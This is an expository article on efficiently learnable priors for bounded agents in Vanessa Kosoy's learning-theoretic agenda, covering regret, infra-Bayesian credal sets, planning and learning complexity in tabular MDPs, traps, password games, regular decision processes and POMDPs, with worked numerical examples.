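# Efficiently learnable priors for bounded agents in the learning-theoretic agenda

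## What a bounded agent needs from its prior

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme that aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa and at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), first described it in 2018 and revised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In an interview with Will Petillo (2023), Kosoy defined an agent as a system that has goals, learns models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. This definition includes humans as well as machines. Its motive is AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intended. With a theory of agents, a researcher could prove that a design is aligned under stated assumptions, much as cryptographers already prove that a system is secure, and any remaining doubt would concern the assumptions.

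The learning-theoretic agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. A program ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. This weighting, the Solomonoff prior, is a formal version of Occam's razor. As observations arrive, programs that predicted badly lose weight, and AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the updated weights. No computer can run AIXI, and limiting the programs' running time typically makes the agent computable but still far too slow.

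Any real agent is bounded, meaning that its computing time is limited. So it needs a different set of starting beliefs, one that it can learn from and plan with using a reasonable amount of computation, and that is still rich enough to describe a complicated world.

### Beliefs, policies and regret

A learner begins with a hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the environment that it considers. For someone predicting coin tosses, the class might be all coins that land heads with some fixed probability. The prior gives each hypothesis a weight before any data come in. Bayesian updating multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to two coins, one fair and one that lands heads nine times in ten. After three heads in a row, the weights are in the ratio 0.125 to 0.729,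 so the biased coin has about 85% of the total.

Unlike coin flips, most environments react to what an agent does. The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the current state, and that state and the agent's action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Snakes and ladders would be an MDP if the player could choose between two different dice, because the current square and the chosen die would determine the probabilities of the next square. If the player saw only the colour of the square, the game would be a partially observable MDP (POMDP). A policy is a rule that picks an action from the history so far. Planning means finding a good policy when the true hypothesis is known, and learning means doing well without knowing it.

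Regret measures how well a learner does. Over T rounds it is

R = T·V − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where V is the average reward per round of the best policy for the true hypothesis, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards the learner actually gets, and E is the expected value. If one slot machine pays 0.6 per pull on average and another 0.5, a player who spends 100 of 1,000 pulls on the worse machine has a regret of 10. What matters most is how regret grows. If it grows like the square root of T, the loss per round shrinks towards zero: about 0.01 after ten thousand rounds and 0.001 after a million.

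AIXI is optimal on average over its prior by construction, but that alone guarantees little about any single environment. However, if regret cannot be negative, a learner whose regret averages B over the prior has regret of at most B/w on a hypothesis of weight w, because that hypothesis alone contributes w times its regret to the average. The guarantee for a hypothesis with a weight of one in a thousand is a thousand times weaker than the average, so choosing a prior also means deciding which environments the agent should learn quickly.

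A trap is an irreversible transition that permanently lowers the reward the agent can reach, such as a step off a cliff. If the agent can discover which step is fatal only by taking it, no regret bound will hold for any learner, so most regret bounds assume that there are no traps.

### Cheap to simulate, expensive to plan in

Computer scientists usually count a method as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time stays below a fixed power of the input size. For an input of size 100, a method that takes n² steps finishes in 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The classic example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from "and", "or" and "not"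 can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables. Few complexity theorists expect that a polynomial-time method for it exists.

NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, so an NP-hard problem may be easy on most inputs. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on typical inputs. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on a typical output. The usual candidate is multiplying two large random primes, since recovering the primes from the product appears to be hard. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from a random one. Stream ciphers, which expand a 256-bit key into gigabytes of apparent noise, are designed to do this. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that either exists, though much of cryptography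 depends on the assumption that they do.

An agent that can simulate an environment quickly usually cannot plan in it quickly. A simulation follows one sequence of actions, but a planner has to find the best sequence, and with two actions to choose from at each of a hundred steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them. For example, in a game based on satisfiability, the agent knows a Boolean formula, sets its variables one at a time, and earns a reward of 1 at the end if the formula is true. A computer can simulate a round almost instantly, but a planner that always found winning moves when they exist would solve satisfiability.

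MDPs with few states avoid the difficulty because the best continuation from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. A planner can keep a table with one entry per state and work backwards from the end. The formula game has no small table, because its state must record every variable set so far. The gap between simulating and planning is wider still in POMDPs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that simulating a POMDP takes polynomial time, while finding even an approximately optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. In degenerate cases, planning can instead be easier than simulating. If one action always gives the highest reward, an agent can act perfectly in an environment that nobody could simulate.

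### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

To act well on its beliefs, a bounded agent needs hypotheses in which it can plan, which are usually ones it can also simulate with little compute. The real world takes a lot of compute to simulate, because it contains the agent's own computer and other agents of similar or greater power. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation ever finishes. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that no computationally feasible hypothesis class can contain the exact environment of such an agent. Learning theorists call a setting nonrealizable when the true environment lies outside the hypothesis class.

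How much harm this does depends on the world. Suppose a learner believes that a coin has some fixed bias and starts with equal weight on every bias. Its predicted chance of heads is (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, the prediction settles near one half, which misses the pattern but gets the frequency right. If they instead come in blocks of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the predicted chance of heads is exactly 2/3 at the end of every block of heads. The run of tails that follows is longer than the whole history before it, so the prediction keeps swinging back and forth forever.

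Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, deals with this by allowing a hypothesis to be a partial description. The hypothesis specifies a credal set instead of a single probability distribution. A credal set is a nonempty set of distributions that is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). For example, "the chance of a wet season is between 30% and 80%" can be true of a climate too complicated for the agent to model. The agent takes the action whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest.

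Suppose a farmer with that belief about the season has to choose a crop. Rice earns 10 in a wet season and nothing in a dry one. Wheat earns 4 in a wet season and 6 in a dry one. Each crop's expected reward is linear in the chance of a wet season, so it is lowest at one of the two extreme points of the set.

| Crop | Expected reward at 30% wet | Expected reward at 80% wet | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
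| Rice | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Wheat | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The rule picks wheat. A Bayesian farmer who put equal weight on the two extremes would assign a 55% chance to a wet season, expect 5.5 from rice and 4.9 from wheat, and plant rice. Checking only the extreme points also works in larger problems, and Aryal and colleagues do this in their software agent, which stores just the extreme points it needs.

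Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, accordingly measure regret against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, which for the farmer is 4.4 a season. If the seasons turn out wet 80% of the time, a farmer who plants wheat every year earns 4.4 a season and has no regret, even though rice would have brought 8. This guarantee is weaker than the ordinary one, and how strong it is depends on the width of the credal set. A set that contains every distribution is true of any world but guarantees almost no reward.

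An infra-Bayesian agent can still learn, because it can treat many credal sets as competing hypotheses and put a prior over them. A designer might start from an intractable simplicity prior over exactly specified worlds, then replace each world with a credal set that contains it and takes little compute to plan with.

### The four requirements

Kosoy's name for the prior that a bounded agent needs is a frugal universal prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four requirements for it:

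1. Hypotheses that are simpler to describe have higher probability.
2. The class is rich enough to contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an algorithm can find an approximately optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the history and the description length of the hypothesis.
4. In the absence of traps, there is a learning algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of the history and has a good regret bound.

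Kosoy suggests polynomial time as one way to make "feasible" precise, and asks for analogous properties when the hypotheses are credal sets. These four requirements are the test for each of the ten cases below.

AIXI's prior meets only the first two requirements, and a class containing only a handful of coins meets only the last two. Meeting all four together is hard largely because of the words "description length". A room with a hundred switches, each on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰ states. If the hypothesis is a table with an entry for every state, ordinary planning methods run in time polynomial in the length of the table, which formally satisfies the third requirement, but no computer could hold the table. If the hypothesis is a few lines of rules about how the switches behave, it is short, as the first requirement prefers, but the third now calls for a planner that finishes without visiting more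 than a tiny fraction of the states. The agent therefore needs to write its hypotheses in a language expressive enough for the second requirement and restricted enough for the third. Kosoy's undated project page, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists work on this among CORAL's main areas. The aim is a theory of how learners can exploit regularities built up from smaller parts, with the hope of exponential savings in both data and computation.

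The fourth requirement does not specify what counts as a good regret bound. Kosoy has in mind one that grows with the complexity of the hypothesis, grows more slowly than linearly with time, and depends on the diameter, which is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another. The diameter matters because an environment where recovering from a mistake takes almost forever is close to having a trap. A simple password-guessing game rules out the most natural bound of this form.

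Kosoy and Pathak give a sharper definition for their own setting. A learner is computationally efficient if it runs in time polynomial in T and in the size of the problem's description, and if its regret is at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in that size, for some fixed α above zero. This regret bound excludes learners that are useless in practice but would pass a weaker test requiring only that regret grow more slowly than T. For example, a learner that needs 2ⁿ steps of computation could idle for 2ⁿ rounds, by which time 2ⁿ steps is a modest amount of work relative to the data it has accumulated. For n = 60, the wait is about 10¹⁸ rounds.

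*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the fourth requirement as "probably strictly stronger" than the third. First, a good learner can serve as a planner. Given a known hypothesis, a computer can simulate it and run the learner inside the simulation. If the learner's regret is low, it soon acts almost optimally, and its behaviour there is the plan. Second, a good planner need not yield a learner. Suppose each hypothesis is the seed of a pseudorandom generator, and the agent earns one point for every bit of output it predicts correctly. An agent that knows the seed can run the generator and predict every bit. Without the seed, no polynomial-time learner does noticeably better than guessing, so regret grows by about half a point per round. Kosoy and Pathak prove both claims for robust bandits, a setting of repeated choices in which an adversary picks each outcome's distribution from a credal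 set. They reduce planning to learning, and construct an example in which planning is easy and learning is computationally hard. Kosoy's "probably" is still warranted for environments in general, since the first claim's argument needs a hypothesis that the computer can simulate efficiently.

Nobody has produced a prior that meets all four requirements, and the main reason to think that one exists is indirect. Neural networks learn a great many real tasks with fairly generic methods, even though in some cases one network provably cannot feasibly learn to imitate another. Kosoy suggested to Petillo that the real world may have special properties that make it learnable, or that the networks may be learning a hypothesis class that captures much of the world but that nobody can yet describe mathematically. This is suggestive, but it does not cover all four requirements. A network's success at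 a task is evidence that the task was learnable, but it does not show that a single class covers all such tasks, or that an agent could plan efficiently with what the network has learned.

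## Small Markov decision processes, traps and passwords

MDPs with few states are the best-understood environments in which a bounded agent can both plan and learn. A table can describe such an MDP completely by listing the reward and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, so learning theorists call it a tabular MDP.

### Planning and learning with a table

A machine is either working or worn. Each round, its owner can run it or repair it. Running a working machine earns 1 but wears it out with probability 1/2. Running a worn machine earns 0.4 and leaves it worn. Repairing the machine earns 0 and ensures that it is working in the next round.

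Value iteration, the standard planning method, counts back from the end. Let W_k(s) be the most reward the owner can expect from state s with k rounds left. W₀ is zero everywhere, and

W_{k+1}(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) · W_k(s′) ],

where r(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all states s′. A working machine should always run. For a worn one, the answer depends on how much time is left.

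| Rounds left | Value if working | Value if worn | Best action if worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | run |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1 | repair |
| 3 | 2.35 | 1.7 | repair |

In the long run the owner earns 2/3 per round, since a repaired machine runs for two rounds on average and then needs one round of repair.

With S states and A actions, each step of backward induction takes about S²A multiplications, which is ten million for a thousand states and ten actions. RL Theory's lecture notes *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* repeat the same update many times to find near-optimal policies. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that planning from a table is P-complete. It takes polynomial time, but using many processors probably cannot speed it up dramatically.

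An owner who does not know the odds has to learn them. UCRL2, an algorithm that Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published in 2010, does this by counting what has followed each action in each state. It works out which transition probabilities are still statistically plausible and plans optimistically, as if the most favourable of them were true. The agent does well if they are true, and otherwise its counts soon show the error and it changes its plan.

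The guarantee depends on the diameter, D, the longest expected time between two states when the agent takes the fastest route. The machine has a diameter of 2, because wearing it out takes two rounds on average and repairing it takes one. With high probability, UCRL2's regret after T rounds is at most

D · S · √(A·T),

times a constant and a logarithmic factor. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer also proved that no learner can guarantee much less than √(D·S·A·T) over all MDPs of a given size and diameter, unless the diameter is very small.

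These bounds compare the agent's total reward with T times the best long-run average reward. According to *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the best policy's expected total differs from this benchmark by at most a constant, the bias span, which measures how much the starting state matters. For the machine, the bias span is 2/3, the value of the round lost to a repair. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions the bias span as a possible replacement for the diameter. Its advantage is that it can stay bounded even with infinitely many states, but unlike the diameter, it depends on the rewards.

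Many results assume instead that the environment resets every H rounds. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the best achievable regret is then about √(H·S·A·T). This bound does not depend on the diameter because a reset undoes every mistake, but an agent in the real world cannot count on resets.

Small MDPs without traps therefore allow feasible planning and feasible learning, which are two of Kosoy's four requirements. They usually fail the requirement to favour simple hypotheses. UCRL2's bound is the same for every transition table of a given size and diameter, so it is no better when the environment follows a simple rule. Kosoy's essay *Entropic Regret I* makes some progress towards a finer guarantee by deriving a regret bound for deterministic MDPs without traps. This bound depends on a dimension of the hypothesis class and on the entropy of the prior, which is roughly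 the number of bits needed to identify the true hypothesis.

### Worlds too large for a table

Small MDPs fall far short of the remaining requirement, richness. A world of n objects with k possible conditions each has kⁿ states, so ten objects with ten conditions each already give ten billion. If each action in the room with a hundred switches flips one switch, any setting is at most a hundred flips away, so the diameter is only 100. But the room has 2¹⁰⁰ states, so UCRL2's bound drops below T, the most an agent could lose, only after about 10⁶⁶ rounds. In *Stringological Sequence Prediction I*, Kosoy counts tabular MDPs among the "simplistic toy models" that are far from anything one might call general intelligence.

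A huge MDP can have a short description. Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. One sentence describes this world, but a full table needs a probability for every action and every pair of the 2¹⁰ states, about ten million entries. Liberatore describes an MDP by a list of true-or-false variables and two circuits, one for the transition probabilities and one for the rewards. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-hard when the input is the circuits, but takes polynomial time when the input is the full table.

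Liberatore's main result concerns the size of a policy, not the time needed to find it. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some MDPs with short descriptions have no optimal policy that fits in a circuit of polynomial size. The hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly hard complexity classes built on NP, and most theorists believe that it does not collapse, meaning that infinitely many of these classes are distinct.

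A variant of the satisfiability game shows how this can happen. The environment generates a random formula of a given length, and the agent then sets the variables. An optimal policy must satisfy every satisfiable formula of that length, so a small circuit for the policy would also give a small circuit for satisfiability, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Even a very long computation in advance would not help the agent, because it would not have enough memory to store the resulting policy.

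Feng and Zhong (2024), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, compare three things an agent might try to represent: the model (the transitions and rewards), the optimal policy, and the optimal values. Their 3-SAT MDP is the satisfiability game with the added option of giving up at once for a reward of 0.5. The agent should play exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the model, but computing the best first action or its value is NP-complete. Any class that contains these MDPs violates Kosoy's planning requirement unless P = NP.

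Feng and Zhong also construct MDPs in which the policy is as easy to represent as the model and only the values are hard to represent. Computing the values is P-complete, so a neural network with a fixed number of layers probably cannot do it, but an ordinary program can in polynomial time. This matters when deciding what a network should learn, but it is not an obstacle to a frugal prior.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* counts MDPs with linear features among the feasible classes that go beyond small tables. In these MDPs, each state and action has a list of known numerical features, and the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in them. But for MDPs where only the optimal values are known to be linear in the features, *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) proves exponential lower bounds on computing time under a standard complexity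 assumption. These bounds nearly match the running times of the best known algorithms.

### Traps

Without resets, the regret bounds above need an environment in which the agent can recover from any mistake. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows why with a pair of environments. Both contain Heaven, where every round brings the best possible outcome, and Hell, where every round brings the worst, and the agent can't leave either one. In one environment, action A leads to Heaven and action B leads to Hell, and in the other the reverse is true.

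Suppose each round gives reward 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and a learner takes action A first with probability p. Over T rounds, its expected regret is (1 − p)T if A leads to Heaven and pT if A leads to Hell. These add up to T, so in at least one environment the learner loses at least half of the available reward on average. More computing power would not help, because the learner sees nothing before its choice that distinguishes the environments.

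Such an agent can still act on its beliefs. If it thinks that A leads to Heaven with 70% probability, it should choose A. The policy with the highest expected reward under the prior is called Bayes-optimal, and it is well defined with or without traps. However, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that approximating this policy is NP-hard when traps are allowed, even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

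A reduction from 3-SAT shows where the hardness comes from. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set so that every clause is true, where a clause looks like "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇". Given a formula with n variables and m clauses, the reduction builds one MDP per clause. In each MDP, the agent sets the variables to true or false in order. As soon as a choice makes that MDP's clause true, the agent enters a sink (a state with no exit) that gives a reward of 1 every round. If the agent sets all n variables without making the clause true, it enters a sink that gives no reward. Each MDP is deterministic, has n + 2 states, and is trivial to plan in. The prior gives all m MDPs equal weight.

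The agent does not know which clause it faces. Each round outside the rewarding sink rules out some clauses, but this cannot help the agent choose, because while it still has variables to set, all it has observed is that it is not yet in a sink. A deterministic policy is therefore a fixed list of n choices, or equivalently an assignment of the variables, and a randomised policy is a mixture of such lists. The agent ends up in the rewarding sink in exactly those MDPs whose clause the assignment makes true, so its long-run expected reward per round is the fraction of clauses that the assignment satisfies.

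The argument also works for runs of modest length. Reaching the rewarding sink takes at most n rounds, so if the formula is satisfiable, the best policy averages a reward of at least 1 − n/T. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment fails at least one clause, and no policy averages more than 1 − 1/m. These ranges do not overlap when T > nm, so a polynomial-time method for Bayes-optimal planning would decide satisfiability.

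Planning remains hard even if an approximation is enough. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas of this type from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. By the same reduction, no polynomial-time planner can guarantee much more than 7/8 of the Bayes-optimal reward unless P = NP. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open the best achievable ratio and whether the problem is harder than NP.

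"A small number of hypotheses" means a number that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With S states and h deterministic hypotheses, the agent needs to track only the current state and which hypotheses it has not yet ruled out, which gives at most S·2^h combinations. A table of these combinations is practical for three or four hypotheses but not for a few hundred clauses.

The example would be easy without the trap. If the losing sink led back to the start, the agent could set every variable to true and, if that failed, set every variable to false. At least one of these assignments satisfies any given clause, so the agent would be in the rewarding sink after about 2n rounds.

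One of Kosoy's ideas for handling traps is the expanding safety envelope. The agent begins with some actions it knows are safe. By exploring them, it may discover that others are safe too, and explore those in turn. A guarantee would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only safe actions discoverable in this way. However, someone has to supply the first safe actions, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concedes that with a rich prior the agent could establish safety only approximately. Kosoy's proposal for agents that run programs on an external computer is also partly a response to traps.

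### The password game

Learning can take exponentially long even when every mistake is reversible. In a game from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a terminal has an n-bit password. The agent types one bit per round, and the state is the string typed so far. The correct password unlocks the terminal, which then gives a reward of 1 per round for as long as the agent stays. A wrong password clears the string. The agent can leave the unlocked terminal and start over, so there are no traps.

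This MDP can be described briefly by its rules and the n bits of the password. Its diameter is less than 2n, because the agent can always finish a wrong entry and then type any bits. But if the password is random, the agent can only try passwords one after another, which takes (2ⁿ + 1)/2 attempts on average, each n rounds long. A 20-bit password takes about ten million rounds and a 40-bit one about 22 trillion.

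The game refutes a natural guess about what a good regret bound should look like. In bandit problems, where the agent chooses repeatedly among options and its choices do not affect later rounds, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy showed that regret grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, and so with the amount of information to be learned. For MDPs one might hope for

R ≤ C · K^α · D^β · T^γ, with γ < 1,

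where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the MDP and how it appears to the agent, and C, α, β and γ are constants. Now let T be n·2^(n−1). By then the agent has had time to try only half of the passwords, so with a random password its expected regret is at least T/2. Meanwhile K and D are roughly proportional to n, which is itself roughly the logarithm of T. The hoped-for bound would limit regret to T^γ times a power of log T, and for large n that is far below T/2.

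The bound fails because it depends on how much information the agent needs but not on how slowly that information arrives. An agent needs only 20 bits of information to learn a 20-bit password, but its first guess reveals about 0.00002 bits on average. A learner with unlimited computing time could predict the output of a pseudorandom generator, but it would still have to find the password by entering guesses.

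The hypothesis class should include passwords because the real world contains them. Relaxing the guarantee seems more sensible than excluding them, since we don't consider a person less intelligent for failing to guess a random password. Kosoy suggests using a measure called sophistication to treat the password as chance instead of as something to be learned.

### States that depend on history

UCRL2 also requires the agent to observe the state. A real agent receives observations and has to work out which parts of the past matter. Regular decision processes (RDPs), introduced by Brafman and De Giacomo (2019), are a fairly mild form of this problem. In an RDP, a finite automaton reads the agent's actions and observations in order, and its state and the agent's next action determine the probabilities of the next observation and reward. An agent that knew the automaton could compute the state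 from its history and plan in an ordinary MDP.

*Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025) uses a T-shaped maze as its example. A signal at the start shows whether the goal lies above or below the junction at the far end of a corridor. In the corridor the agent sees only one of two observations at random, so it has to remember the signal until it reaches the junction. A fixed window of recent observations doesn't retain the signal if the corridor is longer than the window. An automaton containing two copies of the maze, one for each signal, is enough, because it moves through the copy that matches the signal.

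With ten states and four possible inputs, for example, an agent that does not know the automaton faces 10⁴⁰ candidate transition tables. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an earlier regret bound for unknown state representations as extremely weak because it grows with the number of candidates.

Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo avoid comparing all the candidates by reconstructing the automaton from data. Their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in time polynomial in parameters that describe the process. But they need to assume that an agent choosing its actions uniformly at random has a high probability of reaching every state of the automaton.

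This assumption excludes environments like the password game. The game is an RDP with only 2n states, because the automaton tracks only how many bits the agent has typed and whether all of them were right. An agent typing at random unlocks the terminal on average once in 2ⁿ attempts. Kosoy originally asked for a regret bound for RDPs in terms of the diameter and the numbers of states and actions, and later noted that password games arise here too. Since the game has 2n states, two actions and a diameter below 2n, it rules out any bound that is polynomial in those three quantities and grows more slowly than T.

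Kosoy's note calls the assumption "clearly insufficiently general", and the assumption does exclude environments that are easy to learn. One example is a corridor thirty steps long, where each step has a number on the wall and two buttons, one that moves the agent forward and one that sends it back to the start. An agent pressing buttons at random reaches the end about once in a billion attempts. UCRL2 would learn the right button for each number fairly easily, because its bound depends on how many rounds a well-chosen policy needs to get from one state to another, which is about thirty here.

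Deb and colleagues avoid the problem of exploration by learning from a fixed dataset collected by another policy, and focus on reconstructing an automaton from it. The learner must decide whether two histories lead to the same state, which it does by comparing what tends to happen after each. An earlier method compared the probabilities of individual continuations. In the T-shaped maze, the flicker in a corridor of length N can take 2^N forms, so each continuation is very rare and the method needs exponentially many episodes. Deb and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of simple patterns, such as whether a particular observation occurs anywhere in the continuation. If these patterns are enough to tell the states apart, their method does not need exponentially many episodes.

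The amount of data still grows with the number of states, and even a simple rule can require very many states. Cataltepe and Kosoy note that an automaton can be exponentially larger than the regular expression it recognises. For example, an agent might see a random bit every round and earn a reward whenever the bit from thirty rounds ago was a 1. The automaton for this rule has to store the last thirty bits, which takes about a billion states.

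## Partially observable environments

An agent that knows the automaton of a regular decision process can compute the state from its history. In most partially observable environments, an agent cannot do this even if it knows the rules perfectly. A doctor may know exactly how two diseases develop and how often each test errs, and still be unsure which disease a patient has.

A POMDP consists of hidden states, actions and signals. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a) and emits a signal o with probability O(o|s′). The agent sees only the signal. Most of the results below use a version in which the reward depends only on the signal, so the agent learns nothing more from the reward.

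### Beliefs about a hidden state

The agent's belief state, b, is the probability of each hidden state given all its past actions and signals. After action a and signal o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(s′) = O(o|s′) · Σ T(s′|s,a) · b(s) / Z,

where the sum runs over all states s, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the owner of the machine from the previous section can no longer see whether it is working or worn, and collects the earnings only at the end of the year. A working machine rattles in 20% of rounds and a worn one in 80%. As before, running a working machine wears it out half the time. The owner starts out certain that it works and runs it once, which lowers the probability to 0.5. If it then rattles, the probability that it works becomes

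(0.5 · 0.2) / (0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.8) = 0.2.

Another run halves this to 0.1. If the machine is quiet this time, the probability rises to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31.

The belief contains everything in the history that matters for planning, so a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. However, there are infinitely many beliefs. The owner's belief is a single number, and a grid of a hundred values would be enough for planning, but the size of an adequate grid generally grows exponentially with the number of hidden states. Planning directly on histories is no better, since with two actions and two signals there are about 10¹⁸ possible histories after thirty rounds.

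### Planning with a known model

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that planning from a table is easy in an MDP but PSPACE-hard in a POMDP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The proof resembles the reduction in the previous section, where the agent set the variables of a formula without knowing which clause it faced. A prior over several MDPs is equivalent to a single POMDP in which the true MDP is part of the hidden state, so that reduction already proves that POMDP planning is NP-hard. To prove PSPACE-hardness, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis used formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as "there is a value of x₁ such that for every value of x₂ there is a value of x₃ that makes all the clauses true". The environment picks a clause at random without revealing it to the agent. The agent then sets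 the "there is" variables, while coin flips visible to the agent set the "for every" variables. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the end if the hidden clause is true.

The hidden state only has to record the clause, how many variables have values so far, and whether the clause is true yet, so the table stays small. If the quantified formula is true, some strategy makes every clause true for every sequence of coin flips, and its expected reward is 1. If the formula is false, every strategy leaves some clause false for some sequence of flips, so its expected reward is below 1. An optimal planner would therefore decide whether the formula is true, which is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

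The difference from 1 can be tiny. With 20 coin flips and 50 clauses, a strategy might fail only once in 50 million episodes, so the argument does not apply to a planner that accepts a small loss. However, *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites later proofs that even getting within a constant of the best expected reward is PSPACE-hard. Restricting the planner to policies that look only at the latest signal does not solve the problem either, because finding the best such policy is NP-hard, and it can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory.

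Under standard assumptions, these theorems show that no planner is fast on every POMDP. They don't show whether the POMDPs an agent actually encounters are hard. Finite-horizon planning is still possible, since exhaustive search always works given exponential time.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that, over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy achieves more than a given value. Their proof uses POMDPs whose observations carry no information, so a policy is just a string of actions. The question is then whether some string takes a probabilistic automaton to its goal with more than a given probability. This was already known to be undecidable, essentially because there is no limit on how long the string may have to be.

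Whether near-optimal planning is decidable depends on how the agent weights future rewards. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, the rounds after the first hundred make up less than 0.003% of the total weight. A planner can ignore them and still be almost optimal, so only the exact problem is undecidable. With long-run average reward, the benchmark for regret, no such cut-off exists, and even approximating the best value is undecidable.

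### Learning with an unknown model

An agent that does not know the model may need too much data to learn it, or too much computing time to use the data. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where the agent needs too much data, however much computing time it has. The example is a combination lock with two good and two bad hidden states, and each episode has H steps. At each step, one of the A actions keeps the agent among the good states, and any other sends it to the bad ones for the rest of the episode. The agent observes only coin flips until the last step, when it sees whether it has ended in a good state and earns a reward of 1 if so.

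Since nothing before the end indicates progress, the agent has to try whole sequences of actions. With A actions and H steps, it needs on the order of A^(H−1) episodes, or ten billion for ten actions and eleven steps. As in the password game, more computing power would not speed up the search, but the lock needs only four hidden states.

Jin and colleagues avoid such locks by requiring informative signals. They put the signal probabilities in a matrix with one column per hidden state, and assume that there are at least as many signals as states (the "undercomplete" case) and that the matrix's smallest singular value is at least some α > 0. This value is zero if one column is a weighted combination of the others, in which case two different beliefs predict the same signal probabilities. For the rattling machine, the smallest singular value is 0.6. Having many signals is not enough. If one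 of the lock's two signals is split at random into four, there are five signals for four states, but the lock is just as hard to open.

Under this assumption, the algorithm comes within ε of the best expected reward after a number of episodes polynomial in H, the numbers of states, actions and signals, 1/α and 1/ε. It expresses the probability of any sequence of signals as a product of matrices that it can estimate from counts of signals and actions, so it never has to identify a hidden state. It also does not need an accurate model of states that are almost impossible to reach, because they barely affect the reward.

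In each round, the algorithm searches for the most favourable model that fits the counts, together with the best policy for that model. This search includes POMDP planning, for which nobody expects a polynomial-time method. Jin and colleagues also give an algorithm that is efficient in both data and computing time when the starting state and the transitions are deterministic. An agent that knows such a model always knows the current state, so planning is easy. In this case, the signals only need to have a different distribution for each state.

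### Signals that reveal the state

The simplest hard POMDPs give the agent no information at all about the hidden state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi asked what happens if every signal is at least somewhat informative. They call a POMDP γ-observable if

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁

for all beliefs b and b′, where Ob is the distribution of signals that b predicts, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. For example, an owner who is 90% sure that the machine works expects a rattle with probability 0.26, and one who is 50% sure expects it with probability 0.5. The beliefs differ by 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and the predictions by 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, so the ratio is 0.6. It is the same for any two beliefs about the machine, so γ is 0.6.

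Observability does not restrict the transitions. This is useful because a designer can often install better sensors but can rarely change how the world works.

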